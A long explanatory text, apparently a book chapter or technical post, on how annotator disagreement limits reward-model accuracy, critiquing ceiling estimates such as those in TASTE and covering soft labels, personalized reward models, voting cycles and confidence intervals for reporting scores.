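Like GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a reward model can match annotators more often than they match one another by following the majority. On comparisons that split 70–30, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators match each other 58% of the time. A score of 72.0% on data with a reported agreement rate of 63% is therefore possible without leakage or better-than-human judgment.

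A reward model can exceed the 58% agreement rate without always picking the more popular response. If it picks that response with probability *q*, its accuracy on these comparisons is 0.5 + 0.2(2*q* − 1), which is above 58% when *q* is above 70%. An individual annotator's choice also matches the majority's 70% of the time, so the reward model only has to predict the majority's choice better than one annotator's own preference does. Annotators report what they like rather than trying to predict the majority.

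A reward model can learn majority preferences even if each training comparison has only one label, because training pools many similar comparisons. Suppose thousands of them pair a direct answer with a rambling one, and 70% of the labels favour the direct answer. The model minimises its average loss on these comparisons by scoring direct answers higher, so the other 30% of labels shrink the score difference but don't reverse it.

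Other evidence supports this explanation. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* cites 2022 simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui in which models could reach an F1 score of 67% where people reached 57%. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. In Anthropic's check of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

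Anthropic also tested its reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model scored 86%, while people averaged 75% in a later test by another team. Even so, the model made some errors that a careful reader would avoid. For a question about how American presidential elections work, it rated a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) far above an admission of not knowing the answer.

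Agreement is weak evidence of who is right in such cases. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes annotators' agreement with one another from their accuracy against a true answer that nobody has observed. Annotators who share a misconception could agree every time and always be wrong. The highest possible accuracy at predicting their labels would be 100%, and a reward model that reached it would have learned the misconception. A question of tone may have no true answer.

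### Majority labels raise the ceiling

Several annotators can judge each comparison, with their majority choice as the label. A majority is less likely than one person to pick the less popular response. With three votes, the chance that it picks the more popular one is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

where *p* is the share of annotators who prefer that response. The two terms cover a unanimous vote and a two-to-one vote. The table gives the ceiling for test sets in which every comparison has the same split.

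| Split among annotators | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Extra votes help most on comparisons where a clear majority exists but a single label often differs from it. They do almost nothing for near-ties. Reliable labels for very similar responses would require far more than five votes, and no number of votes would help on an exact tie.

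The same reward model also scores higher against majority labels than against single labels. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every comparison and the reward model picks the more popular response 80% of the time. It would score 62% against one annotator's label per comparison, 67% against the majority of three and 70% against the majority of five. Inoshita treats predicting one annotator's label and predicting a majority vote as separate tasks, each with its own maximum accuracy.

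The upper limit on accuracy derived from agreement depends on how many votes determine each label. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, the upper limit is 75.5% when each label is a single vote, about 85% when it is the majority of three votes, and 90% with five. The lower limit stays at 63%, because annotators might still always agree on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest.

### A ceiling calculation that goes wrong

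Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to calculate the accuracy ceiling directly from several votes on each comparison. The votes were professional designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic design, such as posters, flyers and logos, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

The project used nine criteria, including typography, colour harmony and overall preference, and two panels of five designers. For each criterion, four image-generation models each produced a design for each of 80 prompts. Every designer on the relevant panel compared the four designs two at a time, giving six pairs per prompt. The project then converted each designer's six choices into a ranking. Across the nine criteria, there were 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%.

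Zhu and colleagues propose the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four as a natural upper limit for a model trained on these votes, and call it the leave-one-out ceiling. Their formula divides the larger vote count by five, which gives 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.8 for a four-to-one split and 0.6 for a three-to-two split. The average across pairs is 0.741.

But this formula still counts each designer's own vote towards the majority instead of leaving it out. In a three-to-two split, removing one of the three designers in the majority leaves a two-all tie, and removing one of the two in the minority leaves a three-to-one majority against that designer. If a tie counts as half an agreement, the true rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, half the 0.6 that the formula gives.

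| Vote split | Share of pairs | *TASTE* formula | True leave-one-out rate | Agreement between two designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| All pairs, if designers tossed coins | 100% | 68.8% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is a useful check on any proposed ceiling because it shows the result for random votes. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous 2 times in 32, split four to one 10 times and split three to two 20 times. The *TASTE* formula then gives 68.8%, although no predictor could do better than 50%. The paper's main text lists 62.5% as the average for random raters, but the distribution in its appendix gives 68.8%. The designers' 74.1% therefore shows only slightly more agreement than chance, about 5 points above the result for coin tosses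 rather than the 12 implied by the main text.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a second ceiling of 76.7%. It assumes that the best predictor is always right on unanimous and four-to-one pairs and right half the time on three-to-two pairs. This formula gives 68.8% for coin tosses as well, and both of its assumptions fail. Suppose 70% of all designers would prefer design A. If a panel of five splits three to two, the chance that the three chose A is

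$$\frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3^2}{0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 \times 0.7^2} = 0.7.$$

A good predictor can therefore do much better than chance on pairs where annotators split three to two. On pairs where they split four to one, the same calculation gives 93%, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes disagree with the label.

If the panel is a random sample of designers, 57.6% agreement puts the highest possible accuracy at predicting one new designer's label between 57.6% and 69.5%. The frequencies of the three vote splits narrow this range to between about 63% and 69%. At the low end, 47% of pairs would split 79–21 among designers in general and the rest would split evenly. At the high end, 3.5% of pairs would be unanimous and the rest would split 67–33. Both mixtures would produce the vote splits the project observed.

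The benchmark, however, scores models against the majority vote of the five-person panel. Under the same two mixtures, the ceiling for that task is between about 70% and 81%. The published figures of 74.1% and 76.7% fall within this range, although neither formula measures the ceiling. An excellent model might legitimately score 80%, even though the paper warns that any accuracy above 78% is suspect and probably comes from leakage or misaligned labels. A model could do even better by learning these particular designers' tastes, because the same five people judged every pair for a given criterion.

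The mistake has little effect on the paper's overall assessment of current models. The best model trained on the data scored 61.1%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as about half of the possible improvement over chance. With a ceiling between 70% and 81%, that share would be between 36% and 55%. The model also scored only 65.3% on unanimous pairs, where disagreement within the panel can't explain its errors.

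The comparison with people on three-to-two pairs is less sound. The model scored 60.2% on these pairs, and the paper concludes that the model predicts the panel's majority as accurately as a randomly chosen designer. But the human figure of 60% comes from the faulty formula, so it counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority.

### Splitting the annotators into two groups

The error in the *TASTE* formula comes from using the same votes to make a prediction and to score it. Adding votes reduces the error slowly. If annotators chose between two responses at random, the average share of votes in the majority would be 75% with three annotators, 69% with five and 58% with 25.

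The solution is to randomly divide the people who judged each comparison into two groups. The first group's majority vote serves as the prediction, and the second group's individual votes serve as the labels. For example, if the first group votes A, A, B and the second votes A, B, the prediction is A, which matches one of the two labels and scores 50%. The analyst averages these scores over all comparisons, then repeats the procedure with new random splits so that the result doesn't depend on one split. If people voted by coin toss, the expected result would be 50%, as it should be.

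The result will usually be below the ceiling because a small group sometimes picks the less popular response. The expected results for comparisons that split 70–30, where the ceiling is 70%, are as follows.

| People in the predicting group | Expected accuracy against one other person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 9 | 66% |

When one person's judgment is used to predict another's, the accuracy is the agreement rate, which is a lower limit on the ceiling. Predicting from a larger group raises this limit towards the ceiling, and the agreement formula gives an upper limit. If ten people judged each of these comparisons, nine people's judgments could predict the tenth's, and the developer would know that, apart from sampling error, the ceiling was between 66% and 70%. With two judgments per comparison, the range would be 58% to 70%.

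The true leave-one-out rate of 60.2% for *TASTE* comes from a split of this kind, with four designers predicting the fifth. If a test set uses majority labels, the scoring group should be as large as the group that supplied those labels, and its majority vote should be the label. When three people vote on each label, each comparison needs at least four people, three to supply the label and one to predict it.

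Inoshita estimates accuracy ceilings for labels of emotion, offensiveness and irony by splitting each text's annotators into two groups. Half of them, rounded up, supply the estimate, and the rest supply the labels for scoring. The method also adjusts for small groups by using patterns from the whole data set. For example, if most texts of a certain kind divide opinion, three matching votes on one such text are weaker evidence that everyone would agree.

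This adjustment can change the estimated ceiling substantially when there are few annotators. GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, has an average of 3.41 annotators per text. For a version with seven categories, the estimated ceiling is 74.2% without adjustment and 60.9% with one common correction. A standard classifier scored 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first estimate and slightly above the second. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

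Preference data should be easier to handle because each comparison has only two possible winners, but some uncertainty would remain. When five people judged whether each text was offensive, which is also a two-way choice, a public classifier was wrong 33.2% of the time. Estimates of the unavoidable part of that error ranged from 14 to 21 percentage points.

The lower figure includes a correction for careless labelling. Careless labels and real differences in taste both lower the highest possible accuracy on a test set, but a developer can remove careless labels by hiring more attentive annotators. The limit therefore depends on the particular set of labels, and new annotators or guidelines can change it.

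Inoshita treats a model's score as a warning sign if it exceeds the estimated ceiling by more than sampling error allows. The estimate may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the score and the ceiling may be based on different kinds of label. For a reward model, the kind of label is the quickest of these to check. A score measured against majority votes can easily exceed a ceiling calculated for individual votes.

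## When annotators disagree because they want different things

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time, and the best single prediction is right for 60% of people. But a predictor given each person's group could be right every time.

Now suppose nobody has a settled preference, and everyone picks the first response with 60% probability each time they are asked. Agreement is still 52% and the best single prediction is still right 60% of the time, but knowing the annotator's identity no longer improves the prediction.

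When annotators split 60/40 between two responses, one judgment from each annotator can't show whether they want different things or are choosing inconsistently. If they want different things, attentive annotators would disagree just as often, and a policy trained to please the 60% would disappoint the other 40% every time. If they are choosing inconsistently, a developer might hire more attentive annotators or accept that the responses are about equally good.

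### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators either called a tie or said which response was better, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant.

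By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These shares alone don't show that people want different things, because one dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge. If each annotator had a 10% chance of picking the less popular response by mistake, 34% of pairs with four judgments would contain a disagreement, as would 27% of pairs with three. MultiPref has four judgments per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, so occasional mistakes could produce similar shares.

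The stronger evidence comes from reading the pairs. Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each, allowing several causes per pair, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
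| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is present, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
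| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, so people could understandably disagree about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes rather than their errors.

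But the categories describe how the responses differ and don't show that any annotator has a lasting preference. Someone who chose the long necklace answer on Monday and the short one on Friday would produce the same "verbosity" label as two people with fixed, opposite preferences. MultiPref's 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each, enough to check whether the same people keep choosing the shorter answer.

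### How reward models score divisive pairs

A reward model should ideally give two responses similar scores when people are divided about them. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each data set. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, gave scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those where annotators had strong opposing preferences.

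The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify these strongly divisive pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Every reward model that gave one score per response had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. So on these data, a large score difference does not indicate that annotators agree.

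### Choices that go against agreed principles

Another approach is to compare annotators' choices with written principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label which of two responses, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles for chatbots, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safety comparisons.

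Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response, or at least one favoured the same response and none favoured the other. In the second case, Anthropic's annotators still chose the response that no principle favoured 28.9% of the time. In the PKU data, the rate was 14.4% for general preference and 20.0% when annotators judged helpfulness alone.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some may reflect a preference that the 21 principles leave out, such as one for short answers. Others may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator on Anthropic's data, it contradicted the agreed principles only 0.65% of the time, because it was being compared with its own judgments about those principles. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted them 15.6% of the time.

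Reward models went against the principles in 21.0% to 22.9% of cases, less often than Anthropic's annotators did. A model that had learned the majority's preferences would show this pattern.

The researchers then used pairs where principles conflicted to rank the principles by how often annotators sided with each. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories ranked near the top and being helpful near the bottom, but no principle always won. But Buyl and colleagues treat all the annotators as one person, so the inconsistency could come from people who each weigh the principles differently from one comparison to the next, or from people with fixed but opposite priorities.

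### Accuracy against one person's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reward model gains from knowing what a particular user wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question has a rubric listing about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it.

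Without any information about the user, Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72.4% on the arts questions, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Given the rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

The gap of more than 20 points probably overstates how much personal information would help in practice. The same model wrote the responses from the rubric and then used the rubric to judge them, with no user choosing between them, so nearly perfect accuracy is unsurprising. Real users sometimes waver, and the reward model isn't given a list of what they want.

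The scores without a rubric are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues attribute them to an overlap between personal wishes and what most people like, but human raters also rated the rejected responses lower on general quality. On the society questions, average helpfulness was 4.30 out of 5 for rejected responses and 4.97 for preferred ones. A reward model could therefore beat chance by favoring generally better responses, without predicting individual preferences.

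A more realistic test is to give the reward model ten items from the user's history. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary reward models, which had never learned to use it. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric.

Ma and colleagues also trained personal reward models with five methods and compared each with and without a summary of the user. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject on an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 on a 3-billion-parameter one. A plain Bradley-Terry model without the summary scored highest in each subject, at 69.0%, 71.2% and 71.0%. Knowing a user's rubric helps a great deal, but these methods inferred it poorly.

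### Asking the same person again

The most direct way to separate wavering from settled differences is to have annotators repeat some judgments. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be person *i*'s chance of choosing the first response. If repeated choices are independent, the rate *S* at which people repeat their own choice and the rate *A* at which two people agree are related by

$$S - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

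The variance measures how much people's preferences differ. If everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing the first response, the variance is zero and *S* and *A* are both 52%. If 60% of people always choose the first response and 40% always choose the second, *S* is 100%, 48 points above *A*. If each group instead chooses its preferred response 90% of the time, *S* is 82% and *A* is 51%, and a predictor given each person's group would be right 90% of the time.

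Both rates have to come from the same comparisons. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is close to many published agreement rates, but those come from other data, so the similarity doesn't show that people want the same things. The repeat rate does limit how accurate a personal reward model could be on the paper's comparisons. By the earlier ceiling formula, applied to each person separately, the maximum would be between 68% and 80%.

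In PRISM, an existing dataset, annotators scored individual responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of 683 such cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers examined 44 cases of inconsistent scores in which the prompt and response were identical. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent scores the researchers selected, and they depend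 on the researchers' interpretation of each case.

Inconsistent annotators can also look like a group with different values. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who saw only the average ratings might conclude that some annotators were more permissive, but careless answers could explain part of the difference.

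Repeat judgments may also fail to reveal that annotators interpret the instructions differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may repeat their choices perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such misunderstandings, which clearer instructions could fix. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines the possibility that conditions during a session shift a person's choices. Because they may, it is best to collect the second judgment in a different session.

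### Looking for consistent dissenters

A developer can also look for people who keep disagreeing with the rest. In *TASTE*, the collection of designers' votes, Zhu and colleagues found one such person on each panel. On the first panel, the same designer was in the lowest-agreement pair for all five criteria. On the second, one designer was in that pair for three of the four criteria.

Low agreement alone doesn't show why an annotator dissents. A designer who picked at random would agree with each colleague about half the time. So would a designer with an unrelated taste, but a model trained on that person's earlier choices could predict the later ones. A designer who firmly held the opposite taste would agree less than half the time, which is much harder to explain by carelessness.

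Zhu and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to choices on which designers agree, or having the dissenter's work annotated again. Giving agreed choices more weight would be a mistake if many other designers share the dissenter's preferences.

### Looking for voting cycles

When annotators compare three or more responses to a prompt, majority preferences can form a cycle even if each annotator's preferences are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry gives the standard example, known as Condorcet's paradox. One third of a group prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, another third prefers *y* to *z* to *x*, and the last third prefers *z* to *x* to *y*. Two-thirds of the group then prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*.

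Zhu and colleagues use such cycles to test for factions, meaning groups with consistent but incompatible tastes. If five designers ranked four designs at random, 21.1% of prompts would produce a cycle. The observed rates ranged from 6% to 15% across the nine criteria, and four were significantly below the random rate. They conclude from this that there are no factions on any criterion, only a weak shared taste plus individual noise.

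That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose three designers rank the designs A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A. The three win every pairwise vote, so the majority's ranking is A, B, C, D and contains no cycle. The same is true of any two groups of unequal size with opposite, consistent rankings.

Such factions can also match *TASTE*'s other statistics. If 70% of designers held one ranking, 30% held its exact reverse, and a new panel of five designers judged each prompt, votes would be unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 39% and split three to two on 44%. The observed figures were 17%, 36% and 47%. The average rank correlation between two designers would be 0.16, the same as *TASTE* reports for overall preference, and there would be no cycles.

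*TASTE*'s panels were fixed, so this can't literally describe them. But a fixed panel lets researchers check whether the same designers keep voting together, which is a better test than counting cycles.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also calculated cycle rates of 10.7% for people's rankings of sushi and 14.6% for their ratings of films. Both are well below the random rate, even though people have different tastes in films, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that people share the same preferences.

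Social choice theorists have long known that random rankings produce majority cycles unusually often. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman state this result in the title of *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, where "impartial culture" means that every ranking is equally likely. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) discusses exceptions: "antagonistic" populations, such as Condorcet's three groups, in which an overall majority winner is less likely than under random rankings. A high cycle rate would therefore be evidence of factions, but a low one is weak evidence against them.

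The most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, differing preferences about length, is especially unlikely to produce cycles. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it. These preferences are called single-peaked, and if everyone has them, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, describe earlier simulations in which a consistent majority ranking became more likely as more voters' rankings were single-peaked. People who want short answers and people who want long ones could therefore disagree firmly on every prompt without producing a cycle.

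### Training on divided preferences

If several people have judged each pair, the simplest response is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response. If a share *s* preferred A, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -s\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-s)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

With a three-to-two vote for A, *s* is 0.6, and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher than B. If the developer trains on the majority's choice instead, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, as though everyone had preferred A.

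Treating every annotator's choice as a separate training example has much the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues did this with MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. Accuracy barely changed, going from 66.3% to 64.8%, because soft labels mainly reduce a reward model's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

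As a cheaper substitute for repeat judgments, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times and set a larger margin when its verdicts were more one-sided. A ten-to-zero vote gave a margin of 1, seven-to-three gave 0.4 and an even split gave 0. The correlation with estimated human preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several good answers and hardly changed on prompts with one. The method assumes that variation in one model's verdicts resembles variation between people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

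Neither method lets a reward model distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs that leave them indifferent. To make that distinction, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and a high variance suggests that people will disagree. On MultiPref, its accuracy was 66.4%, as good as the ordinary models', and its AUROC for finding strongly divisive pairs was 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.648. Both versions are far from reliable at finding divisive pairs, but they could help a developer choose which prompts to send to more annotators.

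Group and personal reward models score the same response differently for different people, so they are the only option here that could satisfy both sides of a firm 60–40 split. But they need the most data, and they work only if people's preferences are stable enough to learn.

### The case for one shared standard

Some disagreements should not be settled by giving each user what they want. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to apply broad principles to particular cases. Legal theorists such as H. L. A. Hart argued that similar cases should be treated alike, and precedents and appeals limit judges' discretion. Annotators have no comparable limits, even though a language model can repeat their choices across millions of conversations.

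This argument is strongest for safety and factual accuracy. A user may sincerely want dangerous instructions or a flattering falsehood, and a personal reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would train a worse policy. The argument is weak for length and formatting, where satisfying one user's preference does not harm other users. Verbosity and format account for many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, so a developer could personalize a good deal while keeping a single standard for refusals and facts.

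A shared standard has to cover evaluation as well as training. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. In 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the response that asked lost in five. If a developer's guidelines call for refusing or asking in such cases, the judge would mark its model down for following them.

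## Scoring a reward model and reporting the result

Suppose a reward model picks the preferred response in 650 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. Its accuracy is 65%, but another 1,000 comparisons collected the same way would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 68%. Halving its width would take a total of 4,000 comparisons.

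### Small groups and shared prompts

This calculation relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred items. Breaking results down by strength rating can easily produce groups that small. If a reward model is right on 47 of 50 "significantly better" pairs, the usual formula gives an impossible interval of 87% to 101%. The Wilson score interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 84% to 98%.

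The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. They aren't if several share a prompt, because a reward model that misreads a question will probably misjudge several pairs of answers to it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for related items:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}\,(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^{2}}.$$

Here *s*<sub>i,c</sub> is 1 if the model is right on comparison *i* of prompt *c* and 0 if wrong, and *s̄* is its accuracy. If the 1,000 comparisons came from 200 prompts with five pairs each, and results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen from ±3 to ±4 percentage points.

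Resampling is another way to get an interval. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses each paper in many pairs. It repeatedly draws whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculates accuracy each time. For a reward model, the developer would draw whole prompts.

### Comparing reward models on the same pairs

Suppose a second reward model scores 63% on the same 1,000 comparisons. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, but they ignore the fact that both models faced the same pairs. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. If the first model alone is right on *b* pairs and the second alone on *c*, then

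$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad SE \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

If the models differ on 100 of the 1,000 pairs and the first is right on 60 of those, the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% interval runs from just above 0 to just below 4, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance. An exact calculation is slightly less favourable, because 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60–40 about 5.7% of the time. If the developer had tested the models on separate sets of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and a 2-point gap would not be distinguishable from chance.

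The number of pairs on which the models differ matters as much as the gap. If they differed on 400 pairs, with one model right on 210 and the other on 190, the gap would still be 2 points but its standard error would double. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends publishing the differences between models, with their standard errors, and the correlation between the models' results.

A developer can also work out in advance how many comparisons to collect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a simple formula for this and a simulation that accounts for items that are hard for both models. If two reward models differ on 10% of comparisons, about 2,000 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. Treating the two models' results as independent would raise the estimate to about 8,800.

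Comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 paired tests. If all ten were equally good, about two of the tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to a single test of whether any of the models differ. To find out which ones differ, *evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of the 45 p-values to be below 0.11%. If exactly one of two models is right on 100 of the human comparisons, meeting that threshold requires a split of at least 67–33 between them.

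### How the mix of pairs changes the average

Average accuracy also depends on how many pairs are easy. The table shows the average accuracy Llama 2's helpfulness reward model would have on two imaginary test sets, given its accuracy at each strength rating.

| Strength rating | Accuracy | Share of test set A | Share of test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 50% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
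| Slightly better | 60.9% | 15% | 35% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 5% | 35% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **72.5%** | **62.0%** |

The same reward model scores 10 points higher on set A. A model that was 5 points worse at every rating would score 67.5% on set A, which is higher than the original model's score on set B. Averages from different test sets therefore can't be compared.

The mix of ratings can also change within one developer's data. Meta's annotators gave fewer strong ratings as Llama 2-Chat improved, so average accuracy could have fallen from batch to batch even if accuracy at each rating had stayed the same. A developer can correct for this by giving each rating a fixed weight in the average, as long as annotators keep using the ratings in the same way.

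In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) compared average accuracies from different test sets. Their reward model for ChatGLM, a Chinese chat model with 32 billion parameters, scored 65% on an internal test, which they call on par with the roughly 64% they give for Llama 2's largest reward model. They acknowledge the difference in test sets but consider the results comparable because both show how well a reward model predicts human preferences.

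The ChatGLM test pairs came from tasks in the project's human evaluation, where annotators compared the model's answers to 400 Chinese instructions before and after PPO. Annotators could call a tie, and 55% of the results were ties. Hou and colleagues had made the rules for ties lenient so that a win would mean a clear advantage, whereas Meta's annotators had to choose a winner even when unsure. If the ChatGLM test left out ties, its pairs resemble those in Meta's top two categories, where Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 67.5% and 80.7%. ChatGLM's 65% would then look rather weak. But the languages, prompts and annotators also differed, so these scores don't show which reward model is better.

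If the test consisted of the roughly 180 pairs with a winner, the 65% would also have a margin of error of about 7 points. The PPO version won 30% of the comparisons and lost 15%, so always picking the PPO answer would be right on two-thirds of those pairs, slightly more often than the reward model. The reward model may itself have tended to pick the PPO answer, since it was used to train the PPO version.

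### One right response against three wrong ones

On most of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to rank one right response above three wrong ones, so chance is 25%. A reward model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 80% of the time can score anywhere from 40% to 80%. It scores 80% if its mistakes all fall on the same 20% of prompts, and 40% if each mistake falls on a different prompt, because it then fails on 3 × 20%, or 60%, of them. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses, gives a score in between. If the right response has a strength of 4 and each wrong one a strength of 1, the right response beats any one of them with probability 4/5 and comes first among all four with probability 4/7, or 57%. A reward model can therefore score 80% on pairs and 57% on sets of four even if it judges both equally well.

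The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of its six subjects, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus, which tests whether responses stay on topic. Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual subjects. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2% and QRM-Gemma-2-27B second with 76.7%, but Gemini scored much higher on precise instructions (55.3% to 37.2%) and much lower on factual questions (65.7% to 78.5%). The top eight models were within 2 points of one another, and sampling error alone is about 2 points either way for each model.

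### Equal scores

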